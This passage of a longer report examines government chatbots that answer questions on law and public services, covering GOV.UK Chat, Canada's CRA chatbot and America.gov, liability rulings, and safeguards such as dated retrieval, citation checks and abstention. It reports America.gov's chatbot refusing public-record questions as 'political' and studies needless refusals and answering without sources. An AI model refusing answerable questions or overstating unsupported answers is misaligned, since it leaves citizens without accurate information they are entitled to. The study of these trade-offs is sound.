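The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, GOV.UK, tested its chatbot in two public pilots before releasing it. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app over four weeks. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude models and answers only from guidance on GOV.UK.

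The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automatic tools marked the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, which is stricter than checking only for false statements. GDS found that inaccurate answers often covered only part of the question.

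The chatbot answers 88% of the questions that fall within its subject. Some people in the web pilot got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so GDS made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. GDS also reports that the chatbot outscores widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for those assistants.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions in those seven weeks, and that performance matched the pilot. If all the questions were on subjects the chatbot covers, it answered about 13,200 of them, about 1,300 inaccurately. Users asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

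The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on behalf of taxpayers who can't afford advice, tested the chatbot on tax in the month of its launch. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes one good answer, one wrong one and one that could mislead:

- Someone with £5,000 of bank interest asked whether they needed to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors might still require a return.
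- Someone giving a house to their sister asked about capital gains tax. The chatbot answered that none would arise. In fact tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be tax to pay.
- Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter heating payment. The answer began with a confident no. The test is total taxable income above £35,000, so a person with £3,000 from savings or part-time work would have to repay.

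The third answer resembles the one given to the tenant, that the landlord owes €900. The chatbot went on to suggest checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would have missed this. It would have been safer to open with the question about other income.

The group found lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, but it didn't publish a score or the number of questions, and it noted that its sample was much smaller. Both results could be right, because the official figure averages over all topics. The chatbot's sources may also contribute to the difference. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot does not use the tax authority's manuals, so it has only the general guidance for unusual cases.

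In August 2026, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026) still called the tool experimental. GDS planned to start testing it across the GOV.UK website later that year.

### The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbots

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) introduced Charlie, a chatbot for tax questions, in February 2020. Charlie was rule-based, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains, and did not use a language model. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025) reported that by late 2025 people had asked it more than 18 million questions and the agency had spent over $18 million on it.

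In October 2025 Canada's Auditor General published a test of Charlie, and newspapers reported that it was wrong most of the time. The auditors had asked six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, and other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to show how often Charlie was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 4% to 78%, and the interval for the other tools runs from 36% to almost 100%. The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, told a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax. This could explain the whole result, since four of the six questions were about benefits and business taxes.

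The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) mainly covers the agency's telephone service. The table shows how often human agents answered accurately, a comparison that chatbot studies usually lack.

| Source of the questions | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own test calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
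| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

People who turn to a chatbot because nobody answers the phone are giving up a source that is itself unreliable. Measured accuracy depends as much on the questions as on who answers them. On individual taxes, the CRA's phone agents scored 17% on the auditors' questions and 50% on the general questions that real callers asked. Chatbot scores probably vary in the same way, which is another reason not to compare the CRA's results with Britain's 90%.

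The audit also found that the agency's reviewers were too generous. They had rated every sampled business call accurate and complete, but the auditors found 90% accurate and only 50% complete. In one case a reviewer passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. When reviewers found an error, nobody corrected the information the caller had received. Public bodies that assess their own chatbots could also overrate the answers, especially by missing omissions.

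In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie's rules with a generative model. The agency reported an accuracy of about 90% in tests before release, but told parliament that it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. Although an exact count would require that, a random sample of about 860 answers would estimate the rate to within two percentage points if the true rate is near 90%.

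Between 23 February and 30 April 2026, the main tax season, people asked the new chatbot more than 657,000 questions, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If the 90% accuracy rate held, about 66,000 answers were inaccurate, but the agency's announcement gives no accuracy figure for the season. The chatbot is still on the agency's website, where it takes general questions and can transfer signed-in users to a human agent.

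Another Canadian project, AI Answers, has published much more. It covers the whole federal government and uses an OpenAI model to answer from official web pages. In three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, people asked it 7,851 questions, and experts checked about 30% of the answers. The Government of Canada (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7%, with almost equal results in English and French in the last trial. It also reports that only 80.5% of answers in the second trial were both fully correct and useful.

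AI Answers downloads the relevant pages when someone asks a question, so it doesn't rely on an old copy. But the pages themselves can be out of date. While checking the answers, the employment department found outdated instructions on its own site about how to submit forms. Answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors, which a test of single questions would miss.

### America.gov and the control of official answers

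President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask the federal government for information and services. Its chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and bases its answers on official sources. Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led the work, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site's chatbot contradicted the president when the Associated Press questioned it on launch day. Asked a legal question, whether Trump could run again in 2028, the chatbot answered that the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that Trump had already won twice. It added that it was not giving legal advice. Some answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. Asked again about the 2020 election,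 the chatbot replied that it could not answer political questions. It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, although both are matters of public record.

The next day, different users got different answers. At about 9:15 in the morning, the chatbot refused to answer questions from Lotz (2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*) about the 2020 election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. By that afternoon, when the article came out, Lotz was again getting answers like those of the first day. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that day that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

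According to the headline on Weissert's story, the White House stopped the answers, but the Straits Times found it unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House responded only that it would keep updating the site to give the most accurate information. David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel agency, suggested harmless explanations. The model might, by chance, treat a borderline question as political one time and not the next. Gemini and Grok might handle the question differently, or the site might be repeating a stored answer, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause, but warned that the site's guardrails could be steering answers towards the president's views. The agency responsible did not immediately reply when Axios asked what the guardrails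 were.

A wrong or missing answer on America.gov is harder to challenge than a change to a statute. When Congress amends an Act, anyone can compare the new text with the old. A chatbot's operator can change its instructions, model or sources without announcing it, and people can find out only by comparing screenshots, as the reporters did. Two citizens who ask the same question on the same day can also get different official answers.

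Operators need some of this control. The team behind AI Answers added special instructions within an hour of Canada's 2025 budget announcement, and New York's wrong answers stayed online partly because nobody fixed them quickly. But many questions about legislation are also political, such as those on voting, immigration and term limits. A rule against political commentary that also blocked the answer on the 22nd Amendment would withhold a correct statement of law. When America.gov declines to answer, the user also can't tell whether the law is unclear or the operator has blocked the topic.

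The next version, planned for early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications on the site, such as those for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. An error could then end up in the application itself.

### Errors that nobody reports

Most people ask general chatbots, which no public body supervises. In New South Wales, a fireworks company missed a filing deadline because ChatGPT gave it the wrong address for the document. An address is easier to check than the meaning of a provision.

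Incidents like this become public when something visibly goes wrong, but many errors go unnoticed. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives two examples from the CitizenQuery test of questions about British government services. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly limited Guardian's Allowance to guardians of a child who has died. The benefit is for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. An eligible person who believed the answer would not apply, and so would have no refusal to complain about. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly gave a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who followed that advice might pay for a court case and never learn that it was unnecessary.

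Wrong answers that overstate people's rights are easier to discover, because a landlord, employer or tax office will eventually object. When people are wrongly told they have no claim, the error mostly stays hidden, so collections of incidents probably undercount such cases. These collections also can't give a rate for either kind of error, because nobody knows how many similar questions got a correct answer. Press coverage skews them further, because reporters write about shocking errors, such as those of New York's chatbot, rather than mistakes like a wrong subsection number.

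### Who answers for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and then claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026) and held the airline liable.

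The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer to ensure that its information was accurate. Another page of the airline's website stated the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the site over another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, but its reasoning would apply to many company chatbots.

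The month after the ruling, a New York City commissioner mentioned the Air Canada case while publicly discussing the MyCity chatbot and insisted that such a thing "can't happen to government". Government differs in one respect, because an agency usually can't pay a benefit that the statute does not allow, whereas Air Canada could honour a discount it had not meant to offer.

The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). A retired Navy welder who received a disability pension asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The staff gave him a rule that Congress had already replaced, the same error as in the chatbot answer that gives the tenant 28 days. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Court held that the wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.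 Other countries have their own rules on official advice, and a person who can't enforce a wrong answer may still be able to seek compensation or relief from a penalty.

Public bodies also use warnings to limit their responsibility. The Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services* tells people to use the chatbot's information "at your own risk". Yet the Auditor General points out that Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises them complete, accurate, clear and timely information. GDS says its chatbot does not attempt to give advice. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group warns that taxpayers remain responsible for complying with the rules, and recommends taking screenshots of the answers. A screenshot may be the only proof of the answer someone received, since the same question can get a different answer the next day.

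Warnings about errors helped OpenAI, the maker of a general chatbot, win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) in a Georgia court. ChatGPT had given a journalist a summary of a lawsuit that falsely said the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court cited the warnings and the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. Because this was a defamation case, it doesn't decide whether someone who believed a false statement of law could recover their losses.

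Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers public bodies as well as companies, including those behind assistants such as the one on Portugal's gov.pt. It does not require correct answers, so a chatbot that gives the tenant 28 days instead of 14 complies as long as the tenant knows that the answer came from an AI system.

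## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Every safeguard leads to refused questions, more staff work or extra computation. In an October 2026 test on American case law, accepting a model's citation only when a second model agreed cut the share of wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. It also raised the share of questions sent to a person needlessly from 3.0% to 12.7%. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards one at a time, on bills, court decisions, fire regulations or parliamentary speeches. These tests help explain how each safeguard works, but they are less useful for judging how much it would help a tenant asking about the law.

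### Searching only the law that applied

A service can keep old wording out of its answers by storing every version of each provision with its start and end dates, and searching only the versions in force on the relevant date. The imaginary Tenancy Act would have two entries for section 12(1), one with 28 days that ends on 31 December 2024 and one with 14 days that starts the next day. For a tenant who returned the keys on 1 December 2024, the filter removes the 14-day entry before the search ranks anything.

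Storage is no obstacle to keeping dated versions of the law. The collection that Akarajaradwong and colleagues use holds 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 Thai sections, or fewer than four versions per section. They gave 13 models a search tool that covered either today's law or the law in force on the date of the decision. The dated search recovered some of the points that models had lost because of outdated text, but only for models that used the tool. If a model seldom searches, a program should run the dated search for every question.

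The filter needs a date, and people often don't give one. The chatbot then has to ask when the tenant returned the keys, because assuming today's date would bring back the error the filter is meant to prevent. The filter also can't determine which event counts legally, or whether a transitional rule applies a new provision to an old event.

Dates are not enough if the collection also contains proposals. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people can read, question and redraft laws and bills on artificial intelligence. It holds 3,653 versions of 2,318 documents, and records the version, page and character position of each of its 812,537 passages. When someone asks about one version, the system searches only that version. Each document also has a status, such as enacted or proposed. A public service that indexes bills needs to filter by status as well,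 or its chatbot could present a proposal as law.

A search of the right version of a law can still miss another provision that the governing provision refers to. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied this with 131 South Korean fire-safety statutes and regulations in *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA*, the published version of *Beyond Case Law*. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a classification that can require extra equipment such as sprinklers. The fire decree defines a windowless storey but refers to a decree on buildings for how to measure floor area.

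One method raises a provision's score when the top search results cite it, and gives less credit to provisions that nearly everything cites. In a test on 876 real questions that the National Fire Agency had answered, the share of the needed provisions that appeared in the first ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with a weaker search model, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one. The method depends on explicit references, so it would not find the definition in section 2 of the Tenancy Act, which section 12 relies on without citing it.

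### Limits on scope

A service can also restrict itself to certain subjects and documents. This is cheap, and it stops a housing chatbot from answering questions about medicine or foreign law. It doesn't prevent errors within the permitted subjects, and it can reject legitimate questions. The Portuguese system rejected about 6% of legitimate questions about public services.

Content filters run by the companies that host models can also limit a service in ways its operators did not choose. In the test of AI-Voyager, the provider's filter blocked four of 360 questions about public law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, another provider's filter blocked a passage from a criminal case. Demir and Canbaz left out court decisions that triggered such filters, including some with detailed descriptions of sexual violence or homicide.

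These numbers are small, but people seeking protection from a violent partner may have to describe the same things. A public service should test such questions before launch and show a telephone number when the filter blocks a question.

### Copying quotations by position

A model that types out a quotation from a law can change a word or number, for example turning 14 days into 21. To prevent this, the model can write a placeholder, such as "characters 1 to 80 of section 12(1), version of 1 January 2025", which a program replaces with the stored text of the law.

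*Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) presents such a system, ParliamentRAG, for the Italian Chamber of Deputies. It searches 40,416 speeches and summarises what each parliamentary group has said on a topic. The researchers compared it on 15 topics with NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering from documents that a user uploads. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations matched the transcripts word for word, as its design guarantees. The more informative result is that NotebookLM, a strong commercial system, altered or invented about 5% of its quotations.

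Six experts, including parliamentary journalists and policy analysts, then rated both systems' answers without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave ParliamentRAG 4.04 for quality and 4.27 for clarity, against 4.30 and 4.51 for NotebookLM. Overall satisfaction was almost equal (4.24 against 4.27), and none of the differences was statistically significant. NotebookLM ran on a newer language model, so copying by position may not have caused ParliamentRAG's slightly weaker prose. NotebookLM also had an easier search task, because the researchers had already selected about 300 passages for each topic.

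Copying by position protects only the words inside the quotation marks. The model still chooses the passage and writes the sentences around it. An answer that quoted only section 12(1), even exactly, would mislead the tenant with the €900 deposit. A service can reduce this risk by always copying whole sections, so that section 12(2) appears whenever section 12(1) does.

### Showing the passages and writing no answer

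Taranukhin, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Air Travelers*, went further and built a chatbot that doesn't write answers, so no model can misstate a rule in an explanation. It covers the rights of air passengers in Canada. If someone writes that an airline cancelled their flight and damaged their luggage, GPT-4 splits the message into one question about each problem. The chatbot then searches 88 web pages of guidance and shows up to five passages per question, with links.

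For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary RAG system the correct documents for 40 questions and checked its answers by hand. Eleven answers (27.5%) contained a false statement or one that the documents did not support. With only 40 questions, the true rate could be from about 16% to 43%. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4.

Fifteen people then used both the chatbot and Google to look into air travel problems, and rated each on a scale from −3 to +3. They were much more satisfied with the chatbot (2.46 against 1.51 for Google) and found it somewhat more useful (1.75 against 1.46). They found Google slightly easier to use (1.23 against 1.06) and to learn (2.27 against 2.18).

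These ratings show that people liked the chatbot, but not that they understood their rights correctly. Some participants complained of generic responses or had to rephrase their questions. Leaving out a written answer also does not prevent search errors. The search found 83% of the relevant documents, and 22% of the documents it returned were irrelevant.

When a system shows the text of a law without explaining it, readers must work out how it applies to them. A tenant who is shown the whole of section 12 can read the exception, but must still recognise that a letter about a ruined floor counts as "written notice of the deductions". This design suits questions that a single short passage answers, and subjects on which a wrong explanation would do serious harm.

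### Checking a draft's citations

After a model drafts an answer, a program can look up every section it cites. This catches citations to sections that don't exist, but not citations to real sections that don't support the answer. If the lookup uses the dated collection, it also catches sections that parliament had repealed before the relevant date. The benefit depends on the model. On Thai law, the check would have flagged more than half of the sections Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited from memory and none of those Claude Fable 5.1 cited.

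Checking citations of court decisions is much harder. Liu and colleagues tested automatic checkers on 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real legal briefs, containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty. GPT-5, with tools to search legal databases, found 84.4% of the faulty citations and took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It caught 95.2% of quotations with an altered word or two, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Some failures occurred because the text was not accessible, which is a smaller problem for statutes because governments usually publish them for free.

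### Checking each statement against its passage

AI-Voyager checks whether its citations support its answers. The model drafts an answer as separate statements, each with the passages meant to support it. Another call to the model compares every statement with its passages. If support is missing, the system searches again, up to four rounds in all, and deletes any statement that still lacks support.

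Gaikwad and colleagues measured how many of the needed passages appeared in the system's top 15 results for each of 356 questions about AI laws and bills. They then switched off parts of the system.

| Version | Needed passages found | Share of results that were needed | Model calls per question | 95% of questions finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.0% | 67.5% | 8.6 | 15.1 seconds |
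| Without statement checking | 76.5% | 58.3% | 7.1 | 9.3 seconds |
| Without repeated search | 73.7% | 56.2% | 4.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| One keyword and vector search | 80.5% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 18.1 seconds |

Checking statements improves the search because an unsupported statement triggers another search. But a single ordinary search found almost as many of the needed passages as the full system, with less than a quarter of the model calls. For the housing office with 10,000 questions a year, the full system would make about 86,000 calls and the ordinary search about 20,000. The ordinary search was slower despite making fewer calls, but times are harder to compare because they also depend on how quickly the provider responds.

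The experiment measured the passages the system found, not the false statements the check removed. Two auditors rated 100 answers for correctness and agreed almost perfectly, but the paper does not report the ratings. The test by Demir and Canbaz provides better evidence on the check itself. In that test, models differed widely in how many unsupported claims they accepted, so an organisation should test its checker separately before relying on it.

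AI-Voyager uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both to write answers and to check them. In *Commit or Abstain?*, the same model still chose an authority in 67% of the cases where none of the options was right. Choosing an authority is a different task from checking a statement, but the result suggests using another model as the checker.

Statement checking catches misstated provisions and citations that don't support the statements they accompany. It misses outdated wording if the passage is also outdated, and it can miss an exception that the search did not find. For example, if the search found only section 12(1), the statement that the 14 days are over passes the check, and the tenant isn't told about the notice of deductions.

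### Declining to answer

A system should tell users when the governing text is missing, and developers often just instruct the model to do this. *PolicyBot* (Nagarajan, Kumar and Santhiappan, 2025) describes a question-answering system for government policy documents that runs on a consumer graphics card. It uses Google's Gemma 3n E4B, which needs about as much memory as a model with 4 billion parameters. The instructions tell the model to use only the retrieved passages, quote them where possible, and reply "not enough context" if the passages do not settle the question.

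PolicyBot reports choosing Gemma over five other small models after testing them on policy questions, but not how often Gemma declined correctly. The researchers tested the search on scientific claims and the document splitting on Wikipedia articles, and did not study users. The paper therefore shows that such a system can run on cheap hardware, but not how well the instruction works.

Chae and colleagues used a benchmark called SearchFireSafety to test an instruction that told models to choose "cannot be determined" if the text did not contain the answer. They created 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which required two linked provisions. In one test, the models received both provisions. In the other, they received only the provision that refers to the other, so "cannot be determined" was the right choice.

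| Model | Both provisions: right | Both provisions: wrong | Both provisions: declined | One provision missing: declined | One provision missing: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7% | 10.2% | 8.1% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.5% | 14.9% | 5.7% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 84.5% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
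| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 72.1% | 27.9% |

The four models with downloadable weights answered about half of the questions they should have declined. GPT-4o was more cautious, but it also declined 13.4% of the questions it had the text to answer. Given both provisions, Qwen3 32B got slightly more answers right than GPT-4o but about seven times as many wrong, so comparing accuracy alone would favor the riskier model.

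Some of the answers in the last column may have stated the law correctly, because a model can remember the missing provision. GPT-4o answered two thirds of the questions correctly without any text. The test therefore measures whether a model stays within its sources, which matters most where its memory is poor or the law has changed. All five models are also at least a year old.

Legal training made this problem worse. After further training on a collection of legal texts, the two Qwen models answered more questions correctly, both from memory and with the full text, but became less likely to decline when a provision was missing. A developer who tested only for correct answers would have missed this, as with the Thai model that stopped searching after legal training.

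### Wrong answers against refused answers

*Commit or Abstain?* measures this trade-off for legal authority. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion and asks which of several holdings (rulings on a point of law) the passage cites. In 1,670 of the questions, the researcher replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The test compares ordinary language models with decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

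The last two columns of the table apply each model's rates to 10,000 questions, assuming that 1,000 of them have no answer in the collection.

| Model | Type | Chose an authority when none was right | Declined when one was right | Wrong authorities per 10,000 | Needless refusals per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 301 | 2,358 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 410 | 855 |
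| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 565 | 162 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% | 378 | 378 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% | 671 | 252 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% | 811 | 234 |

Jev would produce 77 fewer wrong authorities than Gemini 3.8 Flash but refuse to answer 1,980 more people whose questions had an answer. The example excludes cases where a model picks the wrong authority even though the right one is available. The rates come from American case law, so a service would have to measure its own.

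A decision model can also be used to check another model's answers. If the service accepts Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gives the same one, wrong citations fall from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, but needless reviews rise from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct results barely changes (from 78.5% to 78.0%), and computing costs rise by about 1%. The main drawback is the staff time needed for reviews, which the 12.7% understates because it leaves out the questions that did need review.

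Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Let a wrong citation cost k times as much as a review, so that

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

If a wrong answer is k times as bad as an extra review, Gemini alone has a loss of 18.4k + 3.0, and Gemini with the second opinion has a loss of 9.4k + 12.7. The second opinion is better whenever k is above about 1.1. A tenant given the wrong deadline can lose their claim, while an extra review takes a few minutes, so k is much higher than that for many legal questions. But the number of reviews rises quickly with k. At k = 10, for most pairs of models, the best way of combining them sent more than half of all questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

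A small local model can learn to make these decisions. After about 90 minutes of training on Jev's probabilities, on one workstation graphics card, Qwen3 8B matched Jev's accuracy (63.8% against 63.9%) and declined about as often. Before training, it declined 58.1% of the questions that had a right answer. Training on the correct answers raised its accuracy to 74.9%, but it then chose an authority more often when none was right (38.1%). So an 8-billion-parameter model that is too weak to write legal answers might still help check them on an organisation's own hardware.

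### Will readers check the sources?

Many public services put links under their answers and tell people to check them. Gaikwad and colleagues watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use AI-Voyager to understand two AI bills, after a demonstration that included opening a citation. Participants took citations as a sign that an answer was reliable but rarely opened them. One participant, who described citations as a way to cross-check the sources, said, "I have not checked the sources here."

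The participants had only nine minutes with the chatbot for each bill and nothing at stake, so a tenant who is owed €900 might check more carefully. They were all young adults, and most used AI often. Still, the study suggests that citations can increase trust without helping people notice more errors. The researchers recommend showing the source passage beside each statement and asking readers to confirm a key provision before they draft changes, but they have not tested either idea. PolicyBot hides its passages in a section that readers have to open, which makes checking even less likely.

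Lay people are also willing to act on a language model's legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people living in Britain. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on posts from an online forum, and had both ChatGPT-4o and British lawyers answer them. In two of the experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

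| Group | ChatGPT's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people did not know the source, they preferred ChatGPT's answers by a small but consistent margin. When they did, the preference was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT's average rating was slightly higher in the group that saw the label, so lower trust in ChatGPT doesn't explain the change. A notice that an answer comes from AI, which EU law now requires in many cases, may therefore do little to make people more careful. In the third experiment, participants told the two kinds of answer apart better than chance, so their preference doesn't simply come from mistaking one for the other.

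These ratings measure confidence, not whether the advice was right. For example, in one question a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. Someone without legal training would have little reason to doubt ChatGPT's explanation.

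Schneiders and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they were likely to ask a language model for legal advice, and 58% said so for tenancy law. A public service should therefore assume that many readers will act on an answer as given, and should use the first sentence to state the condition that could change the result, before any yes or no.

### Referral, logs and repeated tests

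When a check fails or a question carries high stakes, the service can pass the question to a person. If the office sent 12.7% of its 10,000 questions to staff and each took 15 minutes, the work would take about 320 hours a year. Staff also make mistakes, as the Canadian audit of tax helplines found, so a referral should include the question, the relevant date, the passages the system found and the reason for the referral. Staff then wouldn't have to start again, and the tenant wouldn't have to repeat the whole story.

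A log lets the service trace the cause of a wrong answer after giving it. AI-Voyager records each search, the passages it used, the result of every statement check and the model that produced the answer. An office that discovers an error in its copy of section 12 can then list every answer that relied on it and write to the people affected, if they left contact details. Logs also reduce privacy, because people ask about sensitive matters such as debt, illness or eviction. The office should therefore store names separately from questions, limit who can read the logs and delete them after a fixed period.

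Test results go out of date because laws and models change. When parliament amends section 12, the office should rerun every test question that depends on it. After a change of model, new instructions or extra training, it should rerun the full set, including questions that the system should decline. A newer model can be less safe, as the rise in invented cases between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 showed. Providers can also update a model without the office asking, so the contract should require notice.

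### A worked release rule

Before testing, the office decides what error rate it will accept at each level of severity. It must also limit needless refusals, because otherwise a chatbot could meet the error limits by refusing every question.

In this example, lawyers grade answers to 500 randomly chosen questions that the office's collection can answer. The limits are illustrative, because the choice of limits depends on what the office and the public consider acceptable.

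| Fault | Example | Limit | Most allowed in 500 answers | Found in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | "The landlord owes you €900", without the exception | 1% | 1 | 4 |
| Medium severity | The right 14 days, with section 9 as the source | 5% | 16 | 9 |
| Low severity | The right 14 days, with section 12(2) as the source | 10% | 38 | 21 |
| Needless refusal | No answer, although section 12 settles the question | 15% | 61 | 40 |

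The allowed numbers are lower than the limits suggest because a chatbot can make fewer errors in a sample than its true rate implies. One percent of 500 is five, but a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would often make fewer than five errors in a sample of that size. It would make one or none less than 5% of the time, but two or fewer more than 5% of the time, so the office allows only one.

The chatbot fails on high-severity errors, even though its four errors in 500 questions are a rate of 0.8%, below the 1% limit. If three of the four concerned deposits, the office could send all deposit questions to staff and retest the chatbot on the rest. If 8% of the office's 10,000 questions are about deposits, staff would receive 800 referrals, which would take 200 hours at 15 minutes each. The second test needs new questions, since developers will have corrected the answers to the old ones. The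 office should also limit the number of attempts, because a chatbot with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 4% chance of passing one test and an 18% chance of passing at least one of five.

Good chatbots would often fail this rule too. With 500 answers, a chatbot with a true high-severity error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 29% of the time. With 2,000 answers, the office could allow 12 such errors, and the same chatbot would pass about 79% of the time. At 10 to 20 minutes per answer, grading would take 330 to 670 hours, instead of 80 to 170 for 500 answers. An office without time for this could have an LLM judge grade most of the low-risk answers.

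After launch, the office should grade a random sample of real answers against the same limits every month. It should also name someone in advance who can switch off a subject the same day.
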